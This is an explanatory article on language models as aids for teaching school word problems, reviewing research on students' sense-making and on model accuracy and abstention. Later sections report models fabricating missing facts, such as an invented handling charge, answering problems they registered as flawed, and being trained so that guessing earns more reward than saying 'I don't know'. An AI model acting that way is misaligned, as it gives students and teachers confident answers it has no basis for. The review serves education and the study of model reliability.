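# Using Large Language Models to Teach School Word Problems: Benefits and Risks

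## What are word problems for, and why do students find them hard?

A word problem is a mathematical task that describes a real or imagined situation in ordinary language. For example, a baker sells 14 rolls before noon and 9 after; how many does she sell that day? Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now answer most school word problems in seconds, but whether they can help students learn to solve them depends on what schools want from word problems and on what goes wrong when students attempt them.

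Word problems appear in texts from ancient Egypt, India and China, and the first printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, mixed merchants' calculations with puzzles, according to *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010). Teachers still use them to drill a procedure or to amuse students. *The effect of word problem formulation on the realistic reactions* (Liptak, 2025) adds that a well-chosen problem can lead a class to a new concept. But schools teach word problems mainly because they want students to practise turning a situation into mathematics and then checking the result against the situation, so that they can do the same at work or in a shop. Researchers call this process mathematical modelling.

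### The steps of a solution

A simple word problem might read, "Anna has 12 stickers, which is 4 more than Ben has. How many stickers does Ben have?" Solving it fully takes six steps.

1. Text: the solver reads the sentences and sees that "4 more" describes Anna's stickers.
2. Situation model: the solver pictures what is happening. There are two piles, and Anna's is taller by 4.
3. Mathematical model: the solver finds an equation, diagram or operation that represents the picture, here 12 − 4.
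4. Calculation: 12 − 4 = 8.
5. Interpretation: the 8 stands for Ben's stickers.
6. Check: Ben should have fewer than Anna, and he does. Adding 4 to his 8 gives Anna's 12.

De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, list nearly the same phases and add a last one, communicating the result. They stress that the process is a cycle, because a solver whose result fails the check goes back to the picture or the equation.

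Many students instead see 12, 4 and the word "more", add, and write 16. This is direct translation, which means turning numbers and keywords straight into a calculation without picturing the situation. It skips from step 1 to step 4 and also rules out checking the answer, because a student who never pictured the two piles has nothing to compare 16 with. The method gives the right answer whenever the keyword happens to match the operation, as it would if the question were how many stickers Anna has when Ben has 8 and she has 4 more.

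Even a careful reader can get stuck on rare words, tangled sentences or awkward arithmetic. In *The relation between text comprehension and computation in mathematical word-problem solving*, Strohmaier, Schons and colleagues varied the difficulty of the language and the mathematics separately in 16 three-line problems and tracked the eye movements of 50 undergraduates. The difficulty of the language affected how much attention the students gave the text on first reading. The difficulty of the mathematics affected how much attention they later gave to both the text and the numbers. So understanding mostly came before calculating, but the students kept drawing on the story while they calculated. Children, who are less practised readers, may work differently.

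### Standard and problematic problems

The sticker problem is a standard problem, or s-problem, which students can solve by applying the right operation directly to the given numbers. In a problematic problem, or p-problem, routine arithmetic fails because the real situation affects the answer or because the question has no answer.

The usual example is a problem about planks. Steve buys 4 planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many 1-metre planks can he saw from them? Multiplying gives 4 × 2.5 = 10, but the correct answer is 4 × 2 = 8, because each plank yields two 1-metre pieces and a half-metre offcut, and two offcuts do not make a plank. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the wood with water. Four containers of 2.5 litres fill ten 1-litre bottles, because water from one container can top up a bottle begun from another.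 The numbers are the same in both problems, so the solver needs to know how wood and water behave to see that only the plank problem requires rounding down before multiplying.

Word problems differ in when students need to think about the real situation. In another item, Carl has 5 friends and Georges has 6, and they invite all of them to a joint party. Students have to consider from the start whether the two share any friends. In the problem about soldiers boarding buses, the division is routine, and students need to consider the situation only at the end, when the leftover soldiers still need seats.

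### What students do with problematic problems

The most famous demonstration appears in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1980), by the elementary-school team of the IREM of Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching. A member of the team told 97 pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked them for the captain's age. Seventy-six pupils (78%) worked out an age from the two numbers. The pupils were in the second and third years of primary school, though later accounts usually describe them as first- and second-graders. *Le problème de l'âge du capitaine* (Vlassis and Demonty, 2015), a set of slides for teachers, reports almost the same figure for a more recent group, in which 79% of 96 pupils in those years answered 36.

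The Grenoble team then wrote six more absurd problems, gave them to 13 classes and asked the pupils what they thought of them. Among 171 pupils in the second and third years, 127 gave a number with no sign of doubt and only 20 said the question had no answer. Among 118 pupils in the fourth and fifth years, 23 gave a number without doubt and 74 said it could not be done. In one class of 28, nine pupils rejected a captain problem and then accepted that a teacher with 7 rows of 4 tables must be 28 years old. When an adult pointed out to a younger child that the child was not 20 years old, he replied that the adult had given him the wrong numbers.

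Children may answer trick questions only to humour adults, but two studies in the early 1990s used problems that have sensible answers. Brian Greer (1993) tested 13- and 14-year-olds in Northern Ireland, and Lieven Verschaffel and colleagues (1994) tested 75 pupils aged 10 and 11 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In both studies, pupils took a written test during an ordinary mathematics lesson, with each problematic problem paired with a standard one. The scoring was generous, so a pupil who answered "10" to the planks problem still earned credit for a realistic reaction by adding that Steve would have trouble joining the half-metre pieces.

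De Corte and colleagues report that in the Flemish study only 17% of reactions to the problematic problems were realistic, while nearly all answers to the matched standard problems were correct. The share of realistic reactions was 49% and 59% on two of the ten problematic problems, and between 0% and 17% on the other eight. Greer's older pupils also had a strong tendency to give unrealistic answers. Researchers then repeated the test in Germany, Switzerland, Hungary, Japan, China and Venezuela and got much the same results, though some had expected their own students to do better.

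A 1983 national survey of American students included this problem: an army bus holds 36 soldiers, and 1,128 soldiers must travel to their training site; how many buses do they need? The division gives 31 with 12 left over, so the answer is 32. Schoenfeld (2007), in *What is Mathematical Proficiency and How Can It Be Assessed?*, reports that of some 45,000 students, 23% answered 32, 29% wrote "31 remainder 12", 18% wrote 31, and 30% got the division wrong. So 70% did the division correctly, but two thirds of those students misinterpreted the result.

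### The rules of a classroom game

Students who answer word problems unrealistically may have the everyday knowledge they need but not use it. Japanese fifth-graders whose test sheet warned that some problems might be difficult or impossible gave 20% realistic reactions, against 15% without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Performance improved much more when the setting changed. In an interview about mathematics, 2 of 20 American sixth-graders answered appropriately when asked how many 40-seat buses 328 senior citizens need. Later the same children had to telephone and order minivans for a class party, with 32 children going and 5 seats to a van, and 16 of them ordered sensibly, most asking for 7 vans. The numbers were easier and the children had met a similar problem before, so the setting may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a rise from 2 to 16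 is hard to explain if the children did not know that nobody can order part of a van.

The thesis *Word Problems in Context* describes a follow-up study in Flanders that tried to get pupils to use this knowledge. The researchers interviewed the 15 pupils who had given the most realistic answers and the 15 who had given the fewest. At the start, the first group reacted realistically 39% of the time and the second 8%. An interviewer showed each pupil a classmate's realistic answer, asked which answer was better, and then gave a stronger prompt, such as a request to draw the situation. By the end, 57% of reactions were realistic. This suggests that many pupils had the knowledge, but a good number kept the routine answer even after seeing the realistic one.

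Researchers call this habit the suspension of sense-making. Students give an answer that they would reject outside school, because school problems seem to call for it. A 13-year-old in Northern Ireland explained that she knew "all these things" but would never think of putting them into a mathematics problem. On this account, students have learned the rules of a game, which De Corte and colleagues list: every problem the teacher sets makes sense and has a solution; the solution is a single exact number; students reach it by calculating with the numbers given, almost certainly all of them; and everyday knowledge does not count.

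The rules are easy to learn because they usually work. Schoenfeld describes how American classes in the late 1970s and early 1980s taught what they called problem solving with pages of near-identical exercises, which students found they could do by picking out the numbers, guessing the operation and ignoring the story. Textbooks encourage the same shortcut with problems that contain keywords, leave out irrelevant information and have a single exact answer. Some of the strongest students follow the rules most closely. When groups of Swedish pupils discussed how far apart two schoolmates live, given only each one's distance from the school, most answered that it depends. The high achievers also saw that it depends but still insisted on giving one number.

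Teachers can pass the rules on. Verschaffel, De Corte and Borghart (1997) gave 14 word problems, half of them problematic, to 332 student teachers in Flanders, and then asked them to mark pupils' answers to the same problems. The student teachers gave unrealistic answers to the problematic half 52% of the time. When marking these problems, they gave full credit to the unrealistic answer in 56% of cases and to the realistic one in 47%. Liptak cites more favourable reports on Chinese student teachers, so training and curriculum may matter.

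The evidence for this explanation is limited and mixed. De Corte and colleagues concede that the list of rules is largely a hypothesis, supported mostly by remarks from interviews and indirect evidence from textbooks and teachers. The findings on age also conflict. One German study found that more children tried to answer nonsensical problems as they moved from kindergarten to fourth grade, which fits the idea that school teaches the habit. But in Grenoble older pupils were more sceptical, and Chinese students also improved with age.

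Written tests can also make students look more thoughtless than they are. In a German study, a fourth-grader called Boris had to find how many 40-seat buses 820 football supporters need, and he wrote 20½. A marker would treat this as a typical mistake, but when asked about it, Boris explained that he meant a twenty-first bus, half full. Other children justified the age they gave for a shepherd by supposing that he received an animal on every birthday. Verschaffel and colleagues note in their 2010 review that it is difficult to tell this kind of reasoning from an excuse made up afterwards. Teachers cannot tell from the answer alone which steps a student took, but they can often find out through a short conversation.

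### How teachers teach word problems well

Good teaching slows students down at the steps that direct translation skips. Drawing helps students build the situation model. A student who sketches four planks and marks the cuts will see the offcuts. It seems to matter that students make the drawing themselves, because illustrations printed beside the planks problem and others like it did not raise the number of realistic answers, even when the researchers highlighted the important detail.

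Sorting problems by type, or schema, helps students build the mathematical model. Most simple addition and subtraction stories are one of three types: two amounts combine, one amount changes, or two amounts are compared. Students who recognise the Anna and Ben problem as a comparison know to look for the larger amount, the smaller amount and the difference, whatever words the problem uses. The types help only if students recognise them from the situation, because a student who treats every "more" as a signal to add is back to direct translation.

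Estimating and checking help students catch mistakes at the end of the process. Thirty buses carry 1,080 soldiers, so an answer of 3 or 300 must come from a mistake in the division. The estimate will not show what is wrong with "31 remainder 12"; to see that, a student has to ask where the last 12 soldiers will sit. Schoenfeld, in *Learning to think mathematically*, cites the same American survey of 1983, in which nine students in ten agreed that there is always a rule to follow in solving mathematics problems. Students who believe this have little reason to look back over their work. Schoenfeld's remedy, which he used with college students on harder problems, was to walk around while groups worked and ask them to justify what they were doing, until they began asking one another.

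Verschaffel and De Corte, in *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School*, tried to change how a class approaches word problems. One class of fifth-graders spent five units of about two and a half hours on realistic problems, working in small groups and then discussing them as a class. The teacher and pupils openly negotiated what counts as a good problem and a good answer. Compared with two classes that followed the normal curriculum, the pupils became more inclined to take reality into account, and a German replication was similarly promising, though both studies were small. Studies of similar later programmes mostly report gains too, but the programmes take time from the rest of the syllabus and demand a lot of the teacher.

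### Where a language model could come in

A model could play four roles. As a solver, it supplies answers and worked solutions. As a problem writer, it produces new problems for teachers. As a tutor, it prompts a student who is stuck, much as the Flemish interviewer did. As a checker, it looks for the step where a student went wrong. In any of these roles, it can support the full process or the shortcut. For example, a model that marks the answer "8 planks" wrong would repeat what many of the student teachers did in 1997.

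A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It breaks the question into small units called tokens, calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Strohmaier and colleagues argue that the way language models work resembles direct translation, since they go from the text to the answer without a situation model, and the five models they tested did worse on problematic problems than on standard ones.

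Evidence that a model helps students learn comes mainly from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign students or classes by chance to work with or without the model. A later difference in results can then be attributed to the model rather than to differences between students who choose to use it and those who don't. The unassisted test, which students take without the model, is the one that counts. Researchers express gains in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores in a group. If a test has an SD of 15 points, a gain of 0.2 SD is 3 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

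## How accurately do language models solve school word problems?

The best language models now solve nearly all the standard word problems that a student types in. They do worse when a problem is given as a picture, and even a correct answer can come with a faulty explanation.

### How a model produces a solution

A language model predicts text token by token, so it handles numbers the same way as words. In an example from Strohmaier and colleagues, a basic model completes "three plus two is" with "five" because it has learned from its training text that this word usually comes next, not because it adds 3 and 2. If "minus" replaces "plus", "one" becomes the likely next word. The model also picks each token with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question.

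Language models that answer at once, without writing out the steps, can do short calculations but are much less accurate on longer ones. Davis reports in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 100% on adding two-digit numbers but only 21.3% on calculations that combined two operations on one-digit numbers, such as (2 + 4) × 6. To answer that question at once, a model has to produce 36 without first writing down that 2 + 4 = 6.

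Models get around this difficulty by writing out their steps. Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and shares them among 9 classes. Once the model has written 6 × 24 = 144, it can use the 144 in its text to work out 144 ÷ 9 = 16. Users of early models found that adding "Let's think about this step by step" to a question often improved the answer. Wrong steps also stay in the text, and a model that builds on one can move further from the right solution. Reasoning models reduce this risk by writing out checks and second attempts before they answer.

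Language models can answer much more accurately when they write out steps first. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested models in 43 languages on 25 multiple-choice questions (11 mathematics, 14 reading) from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 used about 11 tokens per answer and got 78.9% right. At its lowest reasoning setting it used about 110 tokens and got 93.7% right, and at its highest it used about 690 tokens and got 95.7% right, so most of the improvement came from the first hundred or so tokens. A student who uses a chatbot in a quick mode that skips these steps may get much worse answers than the model's published scores suggest.

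Some systems also let the model use a calculator or write a short program for a computer to run. These tools prevent arithmetic errors, which used to be common. When researchers put larger numbers into grade-school problems without changing anything else, the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 fell from 19.7% to 5.0%. But a calculator can't correct a problem that the model has set up wrongly. If the model turns the planks problem into 4 × 2.5, the calculator will return 10.

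### From 16% to 98%

The usual benchmark for this progress is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the researchers designed them all to be within reach of a bright middle-school student. In a typical one, Hansel and Gretel each earn $30,000 a year. He gets a 10% raise and she gets a 15% raise, and the question is how much more she will earn than him.

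GPT-3 solved 16% of these problems without special prompting. In May 2023 Davis wrote that no AI system could yet solve elementary word problems reliably. MBZUAI's *LLMs tackle math word problems* (2024) describes a study in which Ekaterina Kochmar and KV Aditya Srivatsa tested four open models on more than 8,000 problems. The models failed most often on long, hard-to-read problems that needed several operations or outside facts, such as the number of cents in a dollar. All four models failed on 96 of the problems. By 2025 OpenAI's best models were scoring about 98% on GSM8K. Scores then rose on harder school material too. Vals AI stopped adding new models to *MATH 500*, a test of algebra, probability and trigonometry, after scores levelled off near the top. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led that test with 96.4%.

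Models may do well on GSM8K because its problems appeared in their training text. To check, researchers commissioned 1,000 new problems, known as GSM1k, with the same difficulty and number of steps as GSM8K's. According to the summary in *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones showed little or no drop.

However, those scores are mostly for standard problems. Strohmaier and colleagues found 213 studies up to the end of 2024 that tested language models on word problems. Of these, 146 used GSM8K and 64 used SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic stories. Only three used classic tasks from research on how people learn mathematics. Some earlier collections were so predictable that AI models still answered 60% to 80% of the problems correctly after researchers had deleted the question. Most studies also marked answers automatically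 by comparing the final number with the answer key, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the working.

### A test with answers marked by hand

To fill this gap, Strohmaier and colleagues ran their own evaluation in 2025. They assembled 287 problems:

- 100 drawn at random from GSM8K
- 100 drawn at random from SVAMP
- 48 from mathematics education, including 20 published PISA problems and 20 new ones with the same mathematics in a different story
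- 39 classic problems from research on sense-making, nearly all of them problematic

They sent each problem five times to five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. The only instruction was "You're solving a mathematical word problem", because students and teachers seldom write elaborate prompts. The first author read and coded all 7,175 answers, and a second person independently coded 8% of them, with good agreement. They coded whether each answer was right and, when a problem made no sense, whether the model pointed this out, worked around it or refused to solve it.

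Of the 287 problems, 213 were standard, and the models solved between 86% and 100% of these. o3 solved all 213 on all five attempts. It also answered the 20 PISA problems correctly every time, while 15-year-olds in PISA had solved them 41% of the time on average. It got a perfect score on the 20 rewritten versions too, so it was probably not just recalling published answers. On the GSM8K sample, GPT-3.5-turbo gave acceptable answers 82.6% of the time, GPT-5 98.0% and o3 98.6%.

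Scores on SVAMP were lower, at about 92% for o3 and GPT-5, even though its arithmetic is easier. This is probably because 9 of the 100 problems had no sensible answer, which the researchers had not expected. On the classic problematic problems, even GPT-5 gave acceptable answers only 80% of the time.

All of these problems consisted of text alone. When *PISA-Bench* (2025) tested models on PISA tasks with images, the best score was 67.8%.

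### Problems in photographs and in other languages

Students often photograph a problem instead of typing it, which lowers accuracy even when the image is clean. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), models were on average 7.2 points less accurate when the same mathematics problems were given as images instead of text. In 92% of the wrong answers, the model had extracted the problem's text correctly, so a student who checks that the chatbot has copied the problem properly will miss most of these mistakes. The gap remains in newer models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its size varies. In *VisTIRA* (2026), which used a harder set of problems, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.9% with text to 73.9% with images, while two small Qwen3-VL models lost only one or two points.

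Phone photographs add blur, tilt and handwriting. *MathReal* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 photographs of questions from textbooks, exam papers and printed exercises, each with a figure that the solver needs. The best of 40 models scored 53.9% on a sample of them. Poor photography explains only part of the errors, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.8% when given a typed copy of each question and a written description of its figure. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

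Models make more mistakes when a problem's information is in pictures instead of text. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,319 GSM8K problems into sequences of about four generated pictures, so that the solver has to, for example, count crayons or read a price from a sign. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.7% on the written versions and 59.1% on the pictures, while people scored 91% on the pictures. In *M3Kang* (2026), which uses contest problems, people did better on problems with figures than on those without, while models did worse. A drawing that helps a student may therefore make the problem harder for the chatbot. Students can avoid this issue by typing in word problems that have no figure.

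Accuracy varies little among widely used languages. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 scored between 90.4% and 100% in each of the 43 languages that Sapenov and Savelka tested. Missing one of the 25 questions on every attempt lowers a score by 4 percentage points, so most of the differences amount to one or two questions. The models did no worse on questions translated by Google Translate than on the official translations.

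The 43 languages did not include Tamil or Sinhala, the main school languages of Sri Lanka. For *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages*, Kishanthan, Thushalika and colleagues (2026) had fluent speakers write 150 problems separately in English, Sinhala and Tamil, ranging from single sums to finding the largest rectangle with a given perimeter. GPT-4o scored 95.3% in English but 78.0% in Tamil. Gemini 2.5 scored 96.0% in Tamil but 90.7% in Sinhala, so a teacher cannot assume that a model good in one language will be as good in another. Accuracy on basic arithmetic fell little, and the most consistent losses were on problems that mix units. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly read "2 ms" as two milliseconds in English, but in both other languages it read the time as two seconds and gave a speed a thousand times too high. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so schools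 that teach in these languages need to test current ones.

### When the answer is right and the explanation is wrong

A student who asks for help needs every step of the explanation to be right, but most benchmarks check only the final answer. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) evaluated both the steps and the final answers of five OpenAI models, all now at least two years old, on college algebra topics such as factoring and logarithms. On 110 problems, the models gave the right final answer 85.5% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 97.3% of the time.

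The researchers then had evaluators pose as students and ask each model for help with 30 problems. The evaluators told the models to ask questions and give nudges but not the answer. Two reviewers read the 150 conversations and rated 90% of them as good tutoring, on a scale that covered clarity, feedback, support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement. But only 56.6% of the conversations were free of errors. GPT-4o did best, with 75% of its conversations error-free. In six conversations, the final answer was right but an intermediate step was wrong. In four, the model reached a wrong conclusion and refused to accept the student's correct answer.

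This is a strict standard because one mistake is enough for a conversation to fail it. If a conversation contains ten mathematical statements and each has a 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still find it harder to identify a wrong step than to reach an answer. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, found that GPT-5 answered 97.4% of GSM8K problems correctly but identified the earliest mistake in a solution only 49.3% of the time.

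Asking the model how it found an answer is not a reliable check either. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that the model only responds by generating more text. It produces a plausible account of a solution, which may not describe how it reached its original answer.

### What an error rate means in a class

Suppose 30 students each ask a model 10 questions, and the model is right 98% of the time. About 6 of the 300 answers will be wrong. The chance that one student's 10 answers are all correct is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so each student has about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. On average, this will happen to five or six of the 30 students.

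The risk rises quickly as accuracy falls:

| Accuracy | A case with about this accuracy | Bad answers in 300 | Chance of at least one in a set of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | GPT-5 on GSM8K | 6 | 18% |
| 95% | GPT-4o on the Sri Lankan study's English problems | 15 | 40% |
| 90% | DeepSeek-V3 on the same study's Tamil problems | 30 | 65% |
| 80% | GPT-5 on classic problematic problems | 60 | 89% |

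The calculation assumes that mistakes occur at random, but they tend to cluster on particular problems. In the 2025 evaluation, o3 solved every standard problem five times out of five, while all five models failed some of the classic problematic problems almost every time. If a class works through one worksheet and the model reliably fails on question 7, nearly all 30 students will get that question wrong, and comparing answers will give them no reason to doubt it. With a different worksheet, the class may get no wrong answers. A teacher can find many of these problems in advance by running the worksheet through the model several times and checking the answers against their own.

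## Do language models notice when a problem does not make sense?

Language models notice many problems that make no sense, and newer models notice more than older ones. But when Strohmaier and colleagues tested five OpenAI models in 2025, even the best gave an unacceptable answer to the classic problematic problems one time in five. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think a language model never pictures the situation, so it has nothing to check its answer against. Others have found signs that some models register a flaw in a problem internally and answer it anyway.

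### Three kinds of problem, five kinds of answer

Of the 287 problems in the 2025 evaluation, 74 were problematic. Strohmaier and colleagues divided them into three kinds:

- Contextual problems (27) need some knowledge of the world. A grandfather gives his 4 grandchildren a box of 18 balloons to share equally. Division gives 4½ each, but half a balloon is useless, so each child gets 4 and 2 remain.
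- Weird problems (20) have an unrealistic story, but routine arithmetic still solves them. There are 27 unicorns left in the world. A third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. So 9 live in the Highlands and 6 of these are female.
- Non-sensical problems (27) have no answer, because information is missing or the situation is impossible. A shepherd has 360 sheep and 10 dogs. How old is the shepherd?

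Weird problems fit the usual definition of a problematic problem only loosely, because the routine answer is correct. They are still informative, because someone who pictures a story with unicorns in it might well comment on them.

The researchers then sorted every answer into one of five categories.

| Category | What the model does | Example from the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Picks the wrong numbers or operation, or miscalculates | GPT-3.5-turbo concluded from an average height of 140 cm that half the boys must be shorter than that |
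| Solved | Calculates with the given numbers and makes no comment | o3 multiplied $275 a week by a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, which is almost 23 years |
| Noticed | Remarks that something is odd and calculates anyway | GPT-4.1 found that Jill has −3 peaches, called this unusual and carried on |
| Addressed | Adapts the problem or makes an assumption to reach a realistic answer | o3 estimated that sales of Christmas cards in the three months after December would be about zero |
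| Declined | Says that the problem has no meaningful answer | GPT-3.5-turbo replied that the numbers of sheep and goats do not determine the captain's age |

The acceptable response categories depend on the type of problem. For a contextual problem, the model has to address the situation, so "4½ balloons, which is odd" is not acceptable. For a non-sensical problem, the model can address the flaw or decline to answer. For a weird problem, anything except a wrong answer is acceptable.

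### How often the models noticed

On weird problems, the models mostly calculated an answer without commenting on the story. This does little harm, because a teacher who sets the unicorn problem wants the answer 6. On contextual problems, newer models did much better. GPT-3.5-turbo took the real situation into account in 47% of its answers, and o3 in 85%.

The models had the most trouble with non-sensical problems. All five declined to answer in about a third of cases, mostly when the question plainly had nothing to do with the numbers, as with the captain's age. The captain problem is famous, and their training text probably included discussions of it, which may have helped. When the flaw was subtler, newer models sometimes commented on it (16% of answers from o3, compared with 3% from GPT-3.5-turbo) or repaired the problem with an assumption (24% of answers from GPT-5). But o3 solved 29%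 of the non-sensical problems as if nothing were wrong. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that even the most advanced models ignore the flaw in 30% to 40% of such problems.

The 39 classic problems from research on students are about half contextual and half non-sensical. On these, GPT-3.5-turbo gave acceptable answers 51.3% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 56.9%, GPT-4.1 71.8%, o3 79.5% and GPT-5 80.0%. Each model made 195 attempts, so the difference between o3 and GPT-5 is one answer.

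### The rope problem

The models almost always failed one contextual problem, which Greer used with students in 1993. A man wants a rope that will stretch between two poles 12 metres apart, but he has only pieces 1.5 metres long. How many pieces does he need to tie together?

The routine calculation is 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8. Eight pieces laid end to end reach exactly 12 metres, which leaves nothing for the knots. Suppose each knot uses up *k* metres of rope. Then *n* pieces need *n* − 1 knots, and the rope reaches

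1.5*n* − *k*(*n* − 1) metres.

If each knot uses *k* metres of rope, 8 pieces reach 12 − 7*k* metres, which is too short however small the knots are. With 9 pieces the length is 13.5 − 8*k*, which reaches 12 metres only if each knot takes less than about 19 cm. If each knot takes 30 cm, 9 pieces reach only 11.1 metres and the man needs 10, which reach 12.3 metres. He also needs some rope to tie the ends to the poles. A good answer is therefore "at least 9, and probably more, depending on the knots".

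The five models made 25 attempts, and only one, by GPT-5, succeeded. The problem is probably hard partly because 12 ÷ 1.5 is a whole number. The half in 4½ balloons shows that the answer needs attention, but 8 looks like an ordinary answer, so a solver has to think of the knots unprompted. Strohmaier and colleagues describe the same general tendency for models to consider the context only when they cannot solve the problem without it.

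### Problems with missing information

Computer scientists have studied a related failure on a much larger scale. They make ordinary problems unanswerable and measure how often a model declines to answer, which they call abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One dataset, GSM8K-Abstain, consists of GSM8K problems with everything deleted except the final question. The problem about Hansel's and Gretel's pay rises, for example, would become "How much more money will Gretel make compared to Hansel?" The researchers counted a reply as abstention if it expressed doubt or pointed out the missing information.

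The problems in the Synthetic Unanswerable Math dataset have subtler flaws. To create them, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems by deleting a necessary fact, making a fact vague, adding a condition that conflicts with reality, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

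One of the original problems concerns a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? The only possible list is 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the list could also be 27 to 44 with 37 erased, so the question no longer has a single answer. One model assumed without justification that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

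Rewriting problems this way does not always make them unanswerable. Song and colleagues checked 300 of o3-mini's rewritten problems by hand and found that about 87% were unanswerable. For testing, they used 246 problems that people had verified.

Models often answer unanswerable problems even when the prompt invites them not to. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told five small reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so for between 17% and 54% of the unanswerable competition problems. They did better on unanswerable word problems, which are closer to school mathematics, with rates between 31% and 82%. When asked how much a buyer would save by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement, one model made up a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate a definite answer. In other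 cases, the models repeatedly remarked that something was missing until they reached the length limit.

Models seem much more likely to notice a gap in a problem when it is obvious. *Seeing Is Solving* tested six models on 376 middle-school problems that depend on a figure, with the figure left out. The models overwhelmingly declined to answer. A missing diagram is easy to detect, as is the flaw in a question about a shepherd's age, but a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence is not.

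### Does reasoning training help?

The training that makes reasoning models good at solving mathematics problems can also make them less likely to decline to answer a flawed one, even though they write out more steps and so have more opportunities to spot the flaw. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found an average drop of 24% in abstention. When the researchers let one reasoning model, s1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on another set of word problems.

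Song and colleagues found that one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement training and 8% afterwards. In this kind of training, the model gets a reward only when its final answer matches the answer key. A guess that is right 5% of the time therefore gets more reward on average than "I don't know", which gets none.

Song and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" to those. The same model then declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model they trained still declined almost nothing at 10%, and learned to decline only when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a single training example was enough to change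 when a reasoning model declined. So the damage seems to come from what the training rewards, not from reasoning itself.

On the classic school problems, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 beat the ordinary model GPT-4.1 by about 8 points. This is compatible with the results of Song and colleagues. Extra steps can help a model solve a contextual problem such as the balloons, which has a right answer, but a problem with no answer requires the model to stop, which standard training never rewards. The comparison is also rough, because o3 and GPT-5 are much larger than the models Song and colleagues trained, and OpenAI does not publish the details of how it trained them.

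### Tests from 2026

No published study seems to have tested the classic problems on models newer than GPT-5. The 80% figure is therefore the best result as of August 2025, and current models may do better. The 2026 studies used other kinds of questions, and their results are mixed.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that open and closed models answered solvable questions well but declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The researchers also checked whether the models' reasoning identified what was missing. After ordinary reinforcement training on such questions, one model identified the gap 77.8% of the time but declined only 63.6% of the time, so it sometimes found the flaw and answered anyway. When the researchers trained models to state whether a question was answerable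 before trying to solve it, the models declined almost every time they identified a gap.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models' answers with those of 83 adults. Some of the questions were GSM8K problems with one quantity removed. The adults saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then judged whether each new question was answerable. They recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though they found answerable mathematics questions easier to recognise. Every reasoning model was worse than the adults at declining to answer unanswerable questions, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning text but kept reasoning. These were open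 models of modest size, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

Commercial models can differ widely from one company to another. In 2026 Arena, a site that compares language models, published results for more than 80 models on 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the questions far more often than the rest. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half of the time before late 2025, while the newer Claude models pushed back more than 70% of the time. Three language models, one of them a Claude model, marked the answers, and their marks agreed about 80% of the time. None of the questions came from school mathematics, but the results suggest that a company can train a model to challenge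 bad questions.

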